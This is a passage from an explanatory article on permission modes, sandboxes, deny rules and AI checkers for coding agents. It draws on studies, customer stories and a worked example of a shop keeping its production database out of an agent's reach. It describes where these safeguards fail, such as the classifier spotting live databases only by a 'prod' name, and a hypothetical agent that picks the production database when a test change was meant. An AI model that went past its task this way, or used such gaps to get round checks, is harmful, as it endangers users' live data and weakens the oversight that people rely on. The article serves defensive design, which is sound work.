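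These numbers are too small to show whether the file made agents more careful. Because of a setup error, Dhuri also never tested the rules file without the gate on the three boundaries that involved web requests. The gate's advantage is easier to establish because it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The file also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks.

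Rules that people write may also protect them less than expected. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, a third group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed each action by hand.

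The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 unauthorized actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for reading private information would not have blocked any required task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time. Yan assigned some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The participants weren't software developers, and their four categories were much broader than a typical rule for a coding agent. A developer who can name an exact command may find it easier to choose "never".

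For a coding team, this suggests using deny rules for anything the agent never needs to do. Ask rules are more useful for actions that are sometimes right, as long as the prompts are few enough for people to read.

### Choosing a mode

The two companies' documentation suggests roughly these starting points:

| Task | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploring a project before changing it** | Plan mode | `read-only` sandbox |
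| **Sensitive work or unfamiliar code** | Manual mode | `read-only` sandbox, with a person approving anything more |
| **Routine edits with someone watching** | `acceptEdits`, which allows edits and simple file commands in the project | `workspace-write` sandbox, with requests going to the user |
| **A long task whose direction the user trusts** | Auto Mode, preferably with a sandbox | `workspace-write` sandbox, with requests going to Auto-review |
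| **A fixed automated job, such as running tests** | `dontAsk`, which refuses anything not approved in advance | `workspace-write` sandbox, run without prompts |
| **An unattended job in an isolated container** | `bypassPermissions` | Full Access |

The option in the last row is safe only if the container holds nothing worth stealing. OpenAI generally advises against Full Access and warns that a malicious project could leak anything inside the container, including the user's Codex login.

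Someone who doesn't trust an AI checker can still avoid most prompts. Claude Code can run commands inside its sandbox without asking and leave the remaining decisions to the user. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing suits work that stays on one computer, but a task that keeps contacting outside services would bring back many of the prompts.

### What three companies keep for people

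Vorwerck describes how engineers at three companies use Auto Mode. These are Anthropic's own customer stories, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. They are more useful for showing which decisions even satisfied customers don't leave to the checker.

At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou uses Auto Mode for all the code he writes, often in three or four sessions at once. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Agents like this one work towards a measurable target, such as a better score on a driving evaluation, so they can measure whether a change helped. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on Zhou's behalf, he switches to an interactive mode and checks each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything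 in it.

Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, works in sessions of about twenty minutes. He chose Auto Mode as a safer alternative to bypassing permissions. For changes to production infrastructure, he leaves Auto Mode and verifies each action by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Gusto also sends the agents' calls to outside tools through a proxy that inspects them and limits what they can do.

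Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, including non-engineers. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering team, configured Auto Mode not to approve emails or other messages to people. The company also uses standard workflows and records what its agents do. Magnussen says it would be very dangerous to let everyone build their own workflows without those records.

Two of the three engineers handle communication with other people themselves, and the third does the same with changes to live systems. Both are hard to undo, and a sandbox offers little protection once the agent has permission to use the email account or the production login.

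### A small team with two databases

For example, four developers might run an online shop with a code repository, a test database of invented customers and a production database of real ones. They want agents to work on features for an hour or two at a time, so Manual mode would interrupt them too often. They choose Auto Mode with a sandbox and start larger jobs in plan mode, so that a person approves the plan first. In Codex, the equivalent would be the `workspace-write` sandbox with Auto-review.

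The sandbox lets the agent edit the project folder and connect to the test database, the code server and the usual source of software packages. It blocks everything else, including the production database. The agent's login can change the test data, and the developers keep no production login on the machines where agents run. If an agent needs to investigate a problem with real orders, it gets a read-only login to a copy of the data without the customers' details.

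The team also describes both databases in Auto Mode's settings. By default, the classifier guesses which database is live by checking for `prod` in the name, so it would miss the team's live database, `orders-main`.

Four kinds of action always need a person: merging code into the main branch, releasing it, changing the structure of the production database, and changing backups or access rights. The code server enforces the rule on merging, because Auto Mode would otherwise let an agent push directly to the main branch. The production login exists only in a separate release system, which waits for a developer's approval. The team doesn't add a prompt for opening pull requests, since they change nothing in the shop until someone merges them.

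Suppose a developer asks the agent to "add the new column to the database", and the agent finds two database addresses in an old settings file and picks the production one. Several separate protections would have to fail for this mistake to reach customers. The checker wrongly treats the request as permission to change production, but the sandbox blocks the connection. Even if someone had opened the network for another job, the agent would still lack a login. If the old file also contained a working password, the change would go through, and the team would have to repair the database or restore last night's backup, which could lose up to a day's orders.

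The agent might also write a database change that removes a column the shop still uses, and most of these safeguards could miss it. Auto Mode doesn't review ordinary edits in the project folder, and the sandbox allows them. The change might run without errors on the test database if no test uses that column. The developer who reviews the pull request may be the last person able to catch the mistake, so some of the time saved on permission prompts should go into reading the pull request carefully.

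If the team can't separate the databases yet, perhaps because every developer's machine has the production password, Auto Mode alone won't make up for that. Until they can, they should use Manual mode for any task that touches a database and use Auto Mode only on a machine without the password.
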